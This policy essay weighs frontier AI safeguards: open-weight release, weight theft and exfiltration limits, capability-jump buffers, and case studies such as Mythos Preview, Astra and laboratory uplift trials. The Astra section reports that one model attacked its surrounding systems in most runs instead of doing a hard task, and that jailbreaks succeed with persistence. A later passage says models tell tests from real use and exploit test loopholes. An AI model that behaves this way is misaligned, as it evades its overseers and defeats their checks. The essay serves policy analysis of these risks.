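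Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the models from that experiment in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that most of the apparent advantage came from technical differences unrelated to what a model knows. After they accounted for these differences, the filtered model relearned the material nearly as well as the unfiltered one, and they conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering. They studied only one pair of fairly small models, so the question is still open, but a developer can't treat the tenfold figure as a safety margin.

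OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is also discouraging. The company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in the model's training data and saw no clear effect on the model's performance in biology. A stricter filter might do more, but Casper and colleagues point out that a model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when the user supplies a document containing the answer. For now, a developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that some people will use the model without its safeguards.

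### Theft

Model weights can be stolen even if the developer never publishes them. A thief can do anything with the weights that someone who downloads an open model can, but the developer may not know who has the copy, or even that it exists. An open release also benefits researchers, businesses and people defending computer systems, while theft benefits only the thief and anyone the thief supplies. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

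Theft removes the advantage of hosting. In the two-period example, suppose that someone steals the weights during the first period with probability t, and that a stolen dangerous model would cause as much harm as an openly released one. Hosting is then worth 19.5 − 15t, so a 10% chance of theft lowers its value from 19.5 to 18. Keeping the weights secure makes the developer's other decisions reversible. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, which may be months before the developer decides whether to release the model, so security has to be ready before the classifiers.

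With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, which it considered the most experimental of its new measures. The limit works because the files are large. If the weights take up one terabyte, an attacker who has broken in can copy them out in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but needs about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

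Such a limit need not slow down an ordinary text service. A thousand-word answer takes up roughly 6 kilobytes, so even the slow connection could carry about 200 such answers a second.

The limit only slows a theft, and someone still has to notice it during those nine days. An attacker might also shrink the files or find another way to get them out. In May 2025, Anthropic called its controls preliminary and expected to lower the limit over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. It found that setting a limit helped immediately, because staff had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

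In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. The lowest covers amateurs, the third covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth covers the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years of research and probably help from governments.

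Bengio and colleagues were hardly more optimistic in February 2026. They thought developers could make some improvements quickly, but that securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. They also noted that private companies can't see the classified intelligence governments have about likely attackers.

Anthropic left targeted attacks by states out of its ASL-3 standard because it expected a model at that level to add little to what such states can already do. That is plausible for a model that helps amateurs with biology, since a capable state has its own experts. It is much less plausible for a model that a state might want very much, such as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. No company can yet buy adequate protection for a model like that, so a developer has to slow down or accept the risk.

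### Rivals a few months behind

So far, the harm in the example has depended on one developer's decision. If another company is about to publish equally capable weights, withholding the first developer's weights may prevent very little of that harm.

Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match the closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January.

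In cybersecurity the gap is somewhat wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models released up to June, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

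Now suppose that, with probability r, someone else will release an equally dangerous model in time to cause the same harm anyway. The developer's own release then adds only 15(1 − r) to the expected harm, so releasing the weights at once is worth more than waiting if r is above about 30%. Specialists call this added harm marginal risk, and OpenAI used it as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss.

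The weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can use it. If three companies each expect the other two to release, all three may release, and each will have been right about its rivals. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach the High threshold or beyond without any single release making a clear difference. They therefore want developers to consider a release's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

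A delay of a few months can also be useful. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Defenders need to prepare for cases like the one Epoch AI reported in October 2026, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. Browser makers could use several months' warning to deliver their fixes faster.

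How useful a few months' delay is depends on the threat. It is enough time to repair a lot of software, but probably not to build up vaccine stockpiles or introduce screening for orders of synthetic DNA. The open model that follows may also have hardly any safeguards. GLM-5.2, the previous version of Z.AI's model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks when the nonprofit SaferAI tested it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer that withholds its weights should therefore expect to gain a few months and plan how to use them.

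### Benefits that are also lost for good

Waiting also causes permanent losses. A developer that releases a year late can't give people the year of use they missed, and someone the model would have helped that year may have died before the release. The example already counts the lost first period as a loss of 10, so this objection is about the size of that loss. If the benefits were above about 14.3 per period instead of 10, releasing the weights at once would be better than waiting, even at a 5% risk.

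Supporters of open models can point to needs that a hosted service would meet badly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Small, specialised models like these are far from any capability threshold, so they are unaffected when a developer withholds only the weights of its most dangerous models.

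The loss is more serious for people who need a frontier model and can't rely on a hosted one. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights. Hospitals and other organisations may be unable to send confidential data to an outside company. Open weights also keep control of the technology from concentrating in a few firms. Some users also benefit because nobody can withdraw the model. As AISI notes, they can build on it without worrying that the provider will change it or shut it down.

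Hosting is therefore worth less to these users than the example assumed. If it provides only half the benefits of open weights, hosting the model in the first period and opening it in the second if it proves safe is worth 5 + 9.5, or 14.5. Opening it immediately is worth 5. Immediate release would be the better choice only if the benefits of open weights exceeded about 27 per period.

The conflict is hardest to resolve in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same abilities that make a model dangerous. Tse and colleagues list faster response to attacks as a benefit of open weights, since defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines. A company responding to a break-in may not want to send its records to anyone else. A developer could give the weights to a small group of vetted defenders first, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

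## How quickly do dangerous capabilities appear from one model to the next?

The cases for preparing safeguards early and for keeping weights private both depend on how much the next model may differ from the last one. If each generation improves only a little, the latest test results are a good guide to the next model, and a developer can wait until a model is close to a capability threshold before building the safeguards. But if models can go from clearly below the threshold to above it in a single generation, safeguards based on the last results will come too late. Anthropic faced a mild form of this problem in 2025. In February it could determine that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below its biological threshold, but in May it could not determine this for Opus 4.

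Developers usually deal with this by setting a warning line below the threshold, with a gap at least as large as the biggest jump that could plausibly happen before the next test. Suppose a developer scores its models on a scale where 100 marks the threshold, and its last four models scored 52, 60, 71 and 78. The largest gain was 11 points. To allow for surprises, the developer assumes that no model will gain more than 20 points on the one before, and draws the line at 80. The latest model is below the line, and even a 20-point jump would take the next one only to 98. If the next model scores 84, it is still under the threshold, but its successor might not be, so the developer starts putting safeguards in place.

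With this buffer, safeguards that the developer switches on at 80 would probably run for two generations before any model needed them. The models in the example gain about 9 points each on average, so a model that has just reached 80 is more than two generations short of 100. A narrower buffer would shorten that early period, but a model would be more likely to pass 100 without warning. Even the 20-point buffer depends on a guess about the largest jump. If the next model gains 25 points, it goes from 78 to 103 and the developer gets no warning. The buffer also has to be wider if the developer tests less often. With two new models between tests, it would need to be 40 points.

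### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The safety framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines capability thresholds called critical capability levels and sets an "alert threshold" below each one. When Google DeepMind introduced this method in May 2024, it aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also aimed to repeat them after every three months of fine-tuning, since a model can improve a great deal after the main training run.

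Google DeepMind explains in its model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) that if a model does not reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. It also tests outside the regular schedule when it detects a large jump in capabilities.

A model that reaches the alert threshold does not automatically get the full safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first assess how close the model is to the critical level, with help from outside experts where necessary, then write a response plan. Most plans involve safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the threshold instead. It may also move the threshold or test more often if faster progress makes the buffer too small. The company needs some of this flexibility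 because its first guess at a buffer is likely to be wrong, but the same flexibility lets a company that wants to release a model decide that the alert came too early.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company ran its full tests because the model differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models. It found that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge, in some scenarios and at some stages, to meet the threshold. The company needed further study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level, at which a model significantly helps someone with few resources and so substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties.

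Google DeepMind released Deep Think without waiting for that study, with measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse and the power to restrict abusive accounts. This precautionary activation took fairly little extra effort because the company's protection of the weights already met the standard for the critical level. The company also conceded that such an attack is prone to failure and requires specialised skills and restricted tools and materials.

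Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for hacking, and Deep Think reached it too. On one set of tests, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of the 13 hard ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the threshold. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better still at hacking but remained below the critical level. In July, Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that Google had not yet reached a critical capability level. The alert threshold for hacking therefore gave at least six months' warning, and apparently close to a year. For comparison, Anthropic needed at least seven months to build its first biology safeguards.

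The results for weapons are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached six months earlier, but kept the safeguards on. It tested the newer model's Deep Think mode and found the information highly accurate and actionable, though the model still left out details that an attacker would need at critical stages. A more capable model is unlikely to fall below a fixed threshold that an earlier one reached, so the company had probably changed its tests or how it interpreted the threshold.

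Google has since begun releasing its strongest models in stages. In September, Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that cybersecurity defenders would get that model first. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported the same for its successor. Such a release doesn't show that a model has crossed a threshold. The framework lets Google DeepMind skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, as long as it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

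### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had used this kind of release six months earlier. Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had hacking abilities that could reshape cybersecurity, and that it would give the model only to selected organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

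CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes claims that Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into a single attack. Some readers thought these claims justified restricting the model, including the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected the claims were marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who found them "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell how much people had helped it.

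Independent evidence followed over the next two months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, and called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence it could find, and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. An attacker must do both, and the evidence for a leap was much stronger for exploitation.

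Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index to measure exploitation, and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In the Institute's tests, Mythos Preview completed an attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and every other model had failed all ten.

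Sceptics had reason to see little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The version that Glasswing's partners received was much stronger than the unfinished one, so a large part of the jump in capability happened during the development of a single model. A developer that tests too early in training can miss such a jump.

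Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to run its models, so a sudden rise in spending could explain much of the increase. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as extensively.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. The security company AISLE reports that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. The developers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited data transfer tool, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one further flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "particular higher or more advanced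 degree" than the earlier tools.

Curl is an unusually hard case, and other partners were more impressed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. Its clearer advantages over them were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save people time, which matters a great deal to a team with thousands of reports to check.

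Project Glasswing's impressive results don't establish how large the jump in capability was. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release only nine weeks after the first announcement, but defenders had more time than that because Fable 5 had filters and open-weight models needed months to catch up.

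Epoch AI's estimate also suggests how wide a buffer would have to be. Suppose a developer tests every three months and its last model was on trend. To catch a model seven months ahead of trend, the developer would have to set its warning line ten months of ordinary progress below the threshold. At the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, the line would have to be sixteen months below. Over such a period, a developer may release several models, all with safeguards they don't yet need.

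### OpenAI's Astra

Astra went further than Mythos Preview in that its developer, OpenAI, formally placed it above the highest threshold in its framework. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, but on 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

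A change of label can exaggerate a jump, since a model just below a threshold may differ very little from one just above it, but OpenAI's results suggest that Astra's improvement was substantial. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws it is given in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less output to do it. It also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

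Experts then tried Astra on harder targets. Besides the attack on a browser, it found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models at that level.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Nine months earlier, in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Axios had described the Critical level as the one at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI holds that a Critical model can be safe to release with strong enough protection.

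The protection had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take on its own. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and in the company's tests Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence clearly helps. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky and tracked suspicious behaviour across conversations.

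OpenAI set up monitors to limit what Astra might do unprompted. They read its reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. One test gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the systems around them instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but to restrict its most advanced hacking abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

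Astra shows how a warning line helps a developer that already tests its models before release. OpenAI would have discovered Astra's abilities in August even without earlier warnings, so it was unlikely to release the model unprotected by accident. But without earlier preparation, it would have had a finished model with weights worth stealing and a long wait before release. OpenAI had treated its models as High since February, and the High threshold served as a warning line for the Critical one. It had also strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch. Astra was delayed by weeks, partly because of pauses in training.

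### Scores, abilities and risk

A "jump" can mean a change in a test score, in what a model can do, or in the danger it poses, and a large change in one may come with a small change in another. OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag challenges in three months, a gain that looks enormous partly because of where the scores fall on the scale. A simple way to compare models is by their odds of success, the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing. Between those two scores, the odds grew by a factor of about 8.6. The same factor would take a model from 1% to 8% on a much harder test, or a later model from 76% to 96% on the original test, so gains of 49, 7 and 20 points may reflect the same improvement.

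Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones have. Some of these seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, and nobody had predicted them from the smaller models' scores. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

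A ten-step task that earns credit only if every step is right illustrates their explanation. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to 35%, and at 95%, to 60%. The model improves gradually on each step, but its score on the whole task rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic problems, the sudden improvements became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two measures, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

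Gradual improvement is easier to forecast, but it can still make a model dangerous suddenly. An attack on a computer network has to work from beginning to end, and an attacker gains little from completing eight steps out of ten. An all-or-nothing score, which counts only complete attacks, may exaggerate how suddenly a model learned the steps, but it can be the right measure of how suddenly the model became useful to an attacker. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, calls this a dangerous threshold effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, likewise thinks Mythos Preview was roughly what one would expect from a larger model and the time that had passed, but that it had still crossed into frightening territory.

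Developers should score the steps of a task as well as the whole. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 stages, so a developer can see when a model is approaching full control of the target. Google DeepMind similarly asks its models about separate steps in making a weapon. This method requires someone to know the steps, and a model that finds a different route can skip the ones being tested.

A jump in ability also doesn't necessarily bring an equal jump in risk. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the trend in exploitation, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. If earlier models could already find most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, its skill at finding flaws adds less danger than its results suggest. The extra danger may come from exploitation, because a criminal who knows about a flaw can't do harm with it unless they can exploit it.

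### Do smooth trends give enough warning?

If abilities improve smoothly, a developer could follow the trend and prepare when a threshold is near, so standing precautions would be unnecessary most of the time. The record offers some support for this. In December 2025, OpenAI forecast models at its High level, which it had defined to cover those that can build working attacks on well-defended systems from unknown flaws, or that meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Two months later, it released the first model it treated as High. Mythos Preview also had forerunners. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

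Forecasting has also improved since the argument over emergence. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on a task to see how the ability would develop in larger ones. In some cases they could predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That range is smaller than the sixfold increase that Google DeepMind originally allowed between tests.

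Another approach is to track the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in the October update to the *International AI Safety Report* that the length at which the best models succeed half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. It had therefore doubled about every four and a half months, or faster. If a danger began with tasks that take a person eight hours, models on this trend would have reached it within about nine months.

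Forecasts of when a capability will appear can be wrong by months. Mythos Preview came seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, and an error that size would cut nine months of warning to two. A developer that had scheduled seven months of safeguard work to finish on the forecast date could still have all of it to do when the model arrived. A forecast that is accurate enough for planning may be much too rough for a developer to judge when it can safely switch a safeguard off.

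Trends support a less burdensome precaution than permanent safeguards on every model. A developer that already has the general infrastructure can test more often as the threshold approaches and switch on the most burdensome safeguards at the warning line. It also knows something an outside forecaster doesn't, because it decides on the growth in model size that thezvi emphasises months before the model exists. It can therefore widen its buffer for a much larger model and narrow it again afterwards.

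### From ability to harm

Even a real jump in ability may lead to harm only slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is usually much slower than technical progress. Attackers also face practical problems. When OpenAI warned of High models in December 2025, its employee Fouad Matin told Axios that the main change was the models' ability to work for long periods, which helps with brute-force attacks. He said such an attack "would be caught pretty easily" in any defended environment.

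In their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that models did much worse on realistic workplace tasks than on standard tests, which is a further reason for caution about test scores. That gap is a weaker objection to the later cases, because Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system targeted real, hardened software and exploited previously unknown flaws. However, OpenAI's experts chose the targets, and no security team was trying to stop them.

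The obstacles slow some kinds of harm more than others. Someone trying to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and no new model removes those needs overnight. This gives the developer of a hosted model some time to notice misuse and respond, which is a fair argument for accepting a narrower buffer in biology. Software attacks face fewer physical obstacles. An attacker can copy a working attack at almost no cost and use it on many targets, and a criminal group can adopt a new tool without retraining a workforce or waiting for procurement approval.

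Slow adoption also holds back defenders. A company has to learn of a flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade its users to install it, and many users will delay. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Organisations that are slower to change need more time to prepare before those abilities spread.

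## What is the evidence dilemma, and does it favour acting early?

AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of a coming advance without much scientific evidence. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it may be too late for some measures to work at all.

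The dilemma arose while the International AI Safety Report was being produced. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out the next month, OpenAI shared early results for o3, which did better than many human experts on some of the hardest tests available. Bengio added a note at the front saying that there was not yet any information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead warn that policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions". This is a more serious objection than the one in the first edition, because an ineffective rule that nobody can get rid of goes on costing money and may keep out a better one, while an unnecessary rule that soon lapses only wastes some money. The danger of waiting is much the same as before. Society may be exposed to serious harm while researchers collect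 conclusive data.

Both editions are written for policymakers, but neither recommends a policy. The first edition's writing group included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who have publicly disagreed about how much evidence regulators should have before acting. So the dilemma doesn't by itself favour acting early. A developer that cites the danger of waiting to justify its safeguards still has to address the risk that they could be useless and permanent.

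David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma similar to the evidence dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply if proved wrong. He did not conclude that they should restrict new technologies early.

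His advice about technologies also applies to safeguards, since they too can become hard to remove. Anthropic, for example, could not lift the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was harmless.

In their first edition, Bengio and colleagues suggested that early warning systems and safety frameworks might make the dilemma less severe. Some of these call for safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require the developer to produce evidence of safety before it releases a model. Both kinds lead to the same decision if the tests give a clear result. But when the tests are inconclusive, as has become normal in biology, a framework that requires evidence of safety imposes the safeguards, and one that depends on evidence of risk does not.

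### Why quick tests stopped settling the matter

Until recently, a developer could test a model's knowledge of biology in a few days and often get a usable answer. If the model did worse than human experts, the developer could argue that it was unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. This argument began to fail in early 2025. In an essay published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher recalls that o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

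By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but this uncertainty made its case to them weak.

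A good test score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because the tests leave out most of the work. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the procedure by hand. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

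A model can also be more capable in real use than its test score suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability. Developers therefore can't correct for the gap by assuming that real ability is always lower than the score.

A better method is to give people a task and see whether those with AI do better than those without it. Few developers had done this for biological weapons when the safeguards were introduced. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, which ran a two-day planning exercise with eight to ten people in each group.

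### What the laboratory trials found

AI helps beginners a great deal with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who answered biology questions using only the internet with novices who also had AI models. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and it raised the average score on a test of practical virology from 5% to 28%.

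The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write a protocol for recreating a virus. Those with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible one as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Laboratory work has produced a much less clear result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research group, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

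The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and a fully equipped laboratory whose supply list included irrelevant items. The five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. AI made no significant difference to any individual task either, though 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group.

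Very few people in either group completed the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

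The result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks. In the essay for METR, the researcher, who helped run the trial, says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards.

This is the closest thing to a direct check on Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4. In the company's planning exercise, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. In the laboratory, Opus 4 and its competitors together gave beginners a much smaller advantage. That is some evidence that the protections were early, but not that they were pointless, because the range goes up to 2.62 and so includes effects that many people would find alarming.

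The trial may also have underestimated what a determined person could do. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. On the other hand, the researchers gave them a working laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials, combine the steps into one project or keep it secret, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Transformer reports that AISI's studies, unlike this trial, found that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

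A later reanalysis gives a reason to think the result was already out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis suggested that, in one of the central tasks, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what it had seemed.

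Much of the difficulty came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that they handled poorly worded questions badly. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. Until someone runs one, that forecast rests on how the models answer questions, the same kind of evidence that misled the specialists before the first trial.

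### Trials take longer than models do

The trial also shows how slow this kind of evidence is to produce. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, the laboratory work ended in August, the results appeared in February 2026 and the reanalysis followed in November. According to the essay for METR, the project took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still at work. A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Anthropic, which had supported a large laboratory trial, also found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies were complete.

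The METR essay identifies a shortage of skilled people as a greater obstacle to large trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as writing a good set of test questions. The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year to show how far developers could trust the quick tests they run on each model in between. The plan suits only hosted models, because the developer must be able to tighten weak safeguards after a release.

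Evidence is even harder to get for the most serious danger, a model that helps a skilled team design a new weapon. Researchers would have to recruit experts instead of students, decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before, and keep the study itself from producing dangerous knowledge. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists such a team would need. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion and found that most of it came from exercises in which people sought the model's help and it fell short in judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance. By then, the uncertainty about the lower threshold had largely gone, but a similar uncertainty had arisen about the upper one.

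### A probability nobody can measure

Someone who has to decide without good evidence can at least write down what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance that a model will cause some harm if it has no safeguard, H the size of the harm, r the share of the expected harm that the safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if

p × H × r > C.

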